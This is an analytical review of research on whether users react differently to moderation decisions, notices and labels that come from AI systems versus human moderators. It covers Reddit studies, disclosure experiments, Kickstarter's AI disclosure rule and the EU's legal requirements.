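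Still, in their written answers to the survey, 37% of respondents complained that they didn't know why their post was removed, while only 4% mentioned difficulties with automated tools. This fits poorly with the idea that people react strongly to who or what removed their post.

The survey and the later data can both be right. People may say that the sender makes no difference to them and then post less after hearing from a moderator, because intentions are a poor guide to behavior. It is equally possible that the sender makes no difference, and that the gap in the later data comes from which users, communities and cases bots handle.

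### Explanations from bots and from people

The same research group had already compared how users behaved after explanations from bots and from people. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts and linked the explanations users received after a removal to their later posts and removals.

According to the abstract, which a web forum member quoted in the discussion *Transparency in moderation really matters*, offering an explanation reduced the odds that the user would have another post removed. Explanations from human moderators were not significantly better at this than explanations from bots. Both findings are relevant to the later study.

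The sample of 32 million included all the posts that nobody removed, and many removals came without an explanation, so the comparison of bots with people rested on far fewer cases. This reduces the advantage that a null result from such a large sample would usually have over one from an experiment with a few hundred people. Like Zhou and colleagues, the researchers observed what moderators chose to do. Moderators may be more willing to explain a removal to someone who seems to have made an honest mistake, and such a person is less likely to break the rules again anyway.

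The two studies agree more than their headline findings suggest. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert looked at whether users had more posts removed later, which is close to what the resistance score measures. Zhou and colleagues' clearest result was about self-censorship. Bots could easily be no better than people at preventing further violations and still drive fewer users away. Neither study suggests that having a human send the notice improves compliance enough to justify the extra work.

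Explanations may also affect users other than the poster, since moderators often post them as public comments. In the survey, 58% of those who received an explanation got it this way. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (2023) reports that seeing the explanation for another user's removed post significantly affects observers' behaviour. A bot that explains every removal could therefore teach the rules to more of a community than moderators who have time to explain only a few, even if each explanation has the same effect. Measuring only the poster's behaviour would miss this benefit.

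### What the notices said

Wording may also explain the difference between senders, since a bot's stock message and a moderator's own note may read very differently. Zhou and colleagues measured features of the notices' language, such as length, warmth and the use of connecting words, and tested how each related to users' behaviour. They also tested whether these relationships changed with the kind of violation. Of 480 such combinations, 33 remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

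Notices with more connecting words, which are typical of reasoned explanations, were associated with higher compliance and lower resistance for formatting problems than for account issues. This makes sense because a user who understands a formatting rule can follow it immediately. An explanation is less helpful to a user with too little karma, who still has to earn more.

Zhou and colleagues also describe an "irony of effort", in which elaborate messages increase resistance to removals for serious violations. Their evidence is weaker than this suggests. They write that the link between message length and resistance was significantly stronger for harmful content than for account issues, but the difference isn't significant in their table of corrected results (p = 0.103, with a threshold of 0.05). The link is significantly stronger for content-quality problems than for account issues, but content-quality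 problems include low-effort posts and unsourced claims, which aren't the most serious violations.

Even there, the longer message may not have provoked the user. Moderators probably write more when a user has already argued with them or broken the same rule before, and such users are more likely to have more posts removed, however short the notice. If so, shortening the notices would save moderators some time but do little to change users' behaviour.

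## Why experimental results may not hold on working platforms

The Reddit data show what users did after real removals, but not whether the sender's identity caused their behavior. Experiments can establish the cause, but usually by leaving out much of what happens on a platform. There, moderators make inconsistent decisions, users skim their notices, labels appear next to other labels, and people have something to lose. Any of these can make a label's effect larger or smaller than an experiment suggests.

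### Real moderators make different decisions

In most label experiments, every group sees the same decisions, but on a platform, an AI and a human moderator would often decide differently about the same post. In *Hybrid Moderation in Practice*, Barnoy (2026) measured how often they disagreed on ten real comments from AOL, a US news portal whose comment sections run on software from OpenWeb.

There were two comments each for violence, hate speech, personal attacks, sexual explicitness and doxxing (exposing someone's private information). OpenWeb's AI system had either published each comment immediately or held it for approval, and a paid moderator had then approved or blocked it. OpenWeb later asked 863 registered users whether each comment should stay up, without telling them what the AI or the moderator had decided. They made 8,588 decisions.

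The AI published seven of the ten comments and the moderators approved five. Users chose to leave a comment up 66% of the time. The table shows how often each pair agreed, and how often they would have agreed by chance if each had kept its own publishing rate but picked comments at random. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Pair | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
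|---|---|---|---|
| Users and AI | 65% | 56% | 0.19 |
| Users and moderators | 54% | 50% | 0.09 |
| AI and moderators | 60% | 50% | 0.20 |

No pair agreed much more often than chance would predict. Barnoy concludes that users were closer to the AI than to the moderators, which is true of these ten comments. But chance would produce about 6 points of the AI's 10-percentage-point lead, because the AI was about as lenient as the users.

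The lead also depends on few comments. The AI and the moderators disagreed on only four, and about half of the lead comes from one of them, a doxxing comment that the AI published and a moderator blocked. A survey of 863 people gives a precise estimate of what such users think of these ten comments, but ten are too few to show that users generally side with AI. Users also saw each comment without the conversation around it.

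The AI may be lenient partly because a moderator will soon check the comments it publishes, which makes publishing them less risky than approving them for good. If OpenWeb removed the human check, it might set the AI to hold more comments.

These differences matter because people get a notice only when a platform removes something. For the three comments that the AI held, users would have chosen removal 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the five that moderators blocked. If OpenWeb had credited each decision truthfully and asked users how legitimate it was, the AI might have scored higher just because more users agreed with its restrictions.

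A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, going from full disagreement with a decision to full agreement added about 7.4 points to its legitimacy score. If users agreed with the AI 10 percentage points more often than with moderators, the AI would gain:

0.10 × 7.4 = 0.74 points

This would offset nearly all of the 0.78 points by which the algorithm trailed the paid contractor in Pan's experiment. The comparison is only illustrative because the figures come from different people and posts, but it suggests that a modest difference in decisions can matter as much as the label.

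More accurate detection would not resolve all the disagreement. In 35% of their decisions to leave a comment up, users said the comment was toxic but not toxic enough to remove. A platform that used AI to detect and remove every toxic comment would still disappoint these users.

An AI can also do a job differently from a human, which an experiment that changes only the label would miss. In a field experiment reported in Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms*, a human recruiter or an AI voice agent interviewed about 70,000 job applicants, some of whom could choose between the two. Human recruiters then evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive an offer.

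Applicants rated the interviews and the quality of the recruiter about equally across groups, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). This could mean that they didn't mind an AI interviewer, or that a better interview made up for their dislike of one. The result also may not extend to other jobs. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) notes that the experiment involved one recruitment provider and mostly entry-level service roles, and that some applicants refused the AI interview.

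### Users may not notice the label

Researchers can put a label where participants have to read it and exclude people who weren't paying attention, but a platform can't exclude users who skim. Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, excluded about 30% of the people they recruited for three experiments because their answers were inattentive, careless or extreme. In Waddell's news experiment, at most 53% of readers who had seen only the byline could identify the author correctly.

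An invented example shows how much this can weaken an effect. Suppose an AI label lowers trust by 0.20 standard deviations among people who notice it and has no effect on anyone else. If 30% of users notice it, the average effect is:

0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 standard deviations

The sample needed to detect an effect grows with the square of how much smaller the effect is:

(0.20 / 0.06)² ≈ 11

The platform would therefore need about 8,700 users in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, compared with about 790 if everyone noticed the label. A platform that tried an AI notice on 1,000 users and saw no change in their behaviour could not conclude that users don't care who moderates them.

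People who receive many notices have more chances to see the label. If users had a 30% chance of seeing the label on each notice, independently of the others, 83% of them would have seen it at least once after five notices (1 − 0.7⁵). The real figure would probably be lower, because some people never look. Even so, an effect that is almost undetectable after one notice could become important for frequent posters.

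### Other labels change what a label means

Jakesch and colleagues asked people how much they trusted Airbnb hosts after reading the hosts' profiles, all of which humans had written. In the first experiment, participants each read ten profiles. One group believed that the hosts had written all of them, and another believed that an AI had. Average trust was 66.64 out of 100 in both groups.

In the second experiment, participants were told that an AI had written some of the profiles, but not which ones. The more they suspected that a profile was AI-written, the less they trusted its host. As with the pictures in the art test, the suspicion could have caused the distrust or resulted from it.

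The third experiment, with 208 people in four groups, helps separate these explanations. Jakesch and colleagues chose 15 profiles that earlier participants had found typical of AI and 15 they had found typical of people. One group believed that hosts had written every profile. Another saw the AI-like profiles labelled "generated profile" and the rest labelled "regular profile". Relative to the human-like profiles, the AI-like ones scored 4.4 points lower in the labelled group than in the first group.

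Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. They argue that a profile's source helps people decide which host to trust only when it differs between hosts.

The estimates suggest that lower trust in hosts whose profiles were labelled as AI explains only part of the 4.4-point gap between the two labels. Compared with trust among participants who believed hosts had written every profile, trust in the AI-labelled hosts was about 2.4 points lower, and trust in hosts with a "regular profile" label was about 2 points higher. With about 50 people in each group, either difference alone could be due to chance, but the AI label may have put some hosts at a disadvantage partly by making others look better.

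The evidence that AI attribution lowers trust only in a mixed set is weaker, because it comes from comparing separate experiments that used different profiles. Other research also contradicts this claim as a general rule. In Reis and colleagues' medical experiments, each participant saw only one label, and those who saw advice credited to an AI still rated it lower. A mixed set probably makes the source more noticeable, but AI attribution can lower ratings without one.

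Social media feeds show a mix of labels, so experiments that show each person only one may underestimate the penalty there. Removal notices could be different because bots sent 86% of those in the Reddit data, and many users may never have received one from a person for comparison. If a platform introduced human moderators for some cases, its users could think for the first time about whether a person or a bot sent a notice.

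Labels can also affect how much people believe unlabelled content. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an "implied truth effect" found in earlier research, in which putting warnings on some items makes people believe the others more. The effect persisted even when researchers explained the labelling policy. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which labels for AI-generated content similarly increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label, and also reduced belief in true claims made with AI content.

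Some experiments use content that can't show whether labels make people too suspicious of harmless AI images or too trusting of misinformation with human-made images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of image labels, criticises an earlier experiment for showing participants only misleading AI-generated images, so it couldn't test for either effect.

Platforms leave a lot of AI content unlabelled. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and had experts examine 500 of them. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified. The researchers also uploaded AI-generated content with standard signals of its origin, and the platforms labelled 61% of it. A user who takes a missing label as a sign that a post is real will often be wrong, and may be wrong more often as labels become familiar.

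### Simulated and real stakes

Simulated social networks can make experiments more realistic. Ozanne, Bhandari and colleagues (2022) used one in a two-day experiment at Cornell University, reported in *Shall AI moderators be made visible?* They found that people doubted an AI moderator mainly when the harassment was ambiguous. When the harassment was clear, people trusted the AI about as much as they trusted other users, according to Newswise.

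The effect of an AI label across a platform therefore depends on how many of the platform's moderation cases are ambiguous. If nearly everything the platform removes is obvious spam, an experiment on ambiguous harassment will overstate how much users object to AI. Objections could rise if the platform gives its AI more ambiguous cases, even when the system and the label stay the same.

The harassment in the Cornell experiment was between two other accounts. Participants had no post of their own to lose and no reason to care about the site after the second day. Researchers have to study working businesses to find out what people do when the result affects them, and some of the best evidence comes from telephone calls.

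In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company. They randomly assigned customers to a human worker or a chatbot, and varied whether and when customers learned that the caller was a chatbot. Customers who were told learned this at the start of the conversation, after it or after a purchase, according to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019).

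Customers who weren't told they were talking to a chatbot bought as much from it as from proficient workers, and four times as much as from inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who were told also cut the conversation short, and thought the chatbot knew less and had less empathy.

This effect is far larger than most label experiments find, and it concerns purchases rather than ratings. But a customer loses little by hanging up on an unexpected sales call, and the announcement is almost impossible to miss. Someone whose post was removed by an AI can't get it back by refusing to talk to the AI. The experiment shows that a label can have a large effect on behaviour, but the size of that effect is a poor guide to how labels would affect behaviour in moderation.

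Luo and colleagues found that the effect was smaller among customers with earlier experience of AI, which suggests that it may have weakened since 2019. Disclosing the chatbot later also reduced the effect, but customers who learn about it only after buying can't use the information to decide whether to buy.

A newer experiment found a much smaller effect. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Yuqian Xu, Hongyan Dai and Wanfeng Yan worked with a Chinese freight platform whose chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers to offer them loads. All the drivers spoke to a chatbot, so only the disclosure and the chatbot's way of speaking varied. Disclosing at the start of the call that the caller was an AI lowered the response rate by about 11 percentage points, from roughly 85%.

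Disclosure had no significant effect on whether drivers intended to take the load, according to the online appendix by Xu, Dai and Yan. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.8 points, with a margin of error that makes a fall of more than about 2.5 points unlikely. Perhaps the drivers who stopped responding would not have wanted the load anyway. The calls also offered paid work to people who had registered for it, so they had a better reason to keep talking than they would on a sales call.

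The disclosure was slightly confusing. In the sample recordings, the chatbot introduced itself as "an AI customer service" and then as "the dispatcher". Some drivers may not have realized they were talking to an AI, or may have thought a person had taken over, which would make the measured effect of disclosure too small.

People on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter put money into projects that may never deliver anything. In August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to disclose how they used AI. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, used data on 35,832 projects to compare AI-related projects with others in the year before and the year after the rule. They estimate that the rule reduced the money AI-related projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%.

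The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which supports Wang and Liang's conclusion that disclosure caused the fall. But Wang and Liang identified AI-related projects by searching project titles and descriptions for words such as "machine learning" or "ChatGPT". Many backers could therefore see that a project involved AI even without the new disclosure.

Most of the projects classed as AI-related also seem not to have disclosed any use of AI. About 15% of all projects were classed this way. If that share stayed the same after the rule, roughly 3,000 of the 20,514 projects that ended after it were AI-related, but only about 1,200 disclosed. Some of the estimated fall could come from backers losing interest in AI products or from a change in the kinds of AI projects people launched. The Kickstarter results suggest that disclosure may hurt projects considerably, but 39.8%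 is not a reliable measure of the effect.

The extent of AI use and the wording of the disclosure also seemed to matter. Projects lost less when creators explained their use of AI clearly and personally, and more when AI had done most of the work or the disclosure was very enthusiastic. In four further experiments, Wang and Liang found that these differences affected how competent the creator seemed and whether people suspected that claims about AI were exaggerated.

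### What EU law requires

Platforms in the European Union have limited freedom to avoid these drawbacks by not mentioning automation, because the Digital Services Act requires them to disclose any use of it when they notify users of a removal.

The rules for AI-generated content are newer. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. People who use AI to make deepfakes must also visibly disclose this, unless they are acting in a purely personal capacity. Rijsbosch and colleagues report that systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which ended in early December.

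Neither of these AI Act duties falls on a platform just because it hosts someone else's deepfake. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so, and the European Commission's election guidance recommends them, but the law does not directly require them.

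Rijsbosch and colleagues note that neither the act nor its public guidance specifies what an AI label should look like. Platforms can therefore still test different truthful labels, even where the law prevents them from testing unlabeled output.

### An experiment that would settle most of this

The most useful study would randomly assign truthful notices about who made a decision on a working platform, then follow users for months. It would have to vary both who makes the decision and how clearly the notice identifies them, because the AI's decisions and the AI label can affect users separately.

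A platform could randomly assign suitable cases to an AI or a human moderator, leaving out emergencies such as threats of violence. For each removal, it would then choose at random between two notices, one naming the decision-maker in the first line and the other naming it further down. Both notices would be true and contain what the law requires.

Comparing the two notices among posts removed by the AI would measure the effect of making its role prominent. The same comparison for human moderators would test whether naming any decision-maker changes how users react. To measure the effect of the decisions themselves, researchers would have to follow everyone whose post went to the AI or a moderator, including those whose posts stayed up. Barnoy's results suggest that an AI and a moderator would remove different posts, so comparing only the users who lost posts would mean comparing different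 kinds of posts.

The main outcomes would be whether users kept posting, broke the rules again, appealed or left. Researchers would need to record bans separately so they didn't mistake a banned user's silence for resentment. They could also ask a small random sample of users who they thought had made the decision. Asking everyone would make users pay more attention to the notices and their source than they normally do.

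The platform could test the Replicant Effect by having only the AI decide on removals in some communities, only people in others, and both in the rest. It would have to assign whole communities at random, because users in the same community see and discuss one another's removals.

Outside researchers can't test most of these effects on working platforms without the platforms' help. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) explains that experiments on closed platforms usually rely on what any user can do, such as posting, replying or buying advertisements, without control over the underlying system. Researchers can observe natural behaviour this way, but they can't change who moderates a post or what the official notice says. Platforms also have a reason to avoid such experiments, since the results could show that a legally required disclosure or a cheaper AI moderator drives users away.

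The moderators of a large Reddit community could run a smaller version by varying only the notices. If they removed posts by 50 different users a day, they would reach the 8,700 people in the earlier example in about six months. That would be enough to detect a small average effect of naming the decision-maker more prominently, but testing whether the effect differs between AI and human decisions would take several times as many people.
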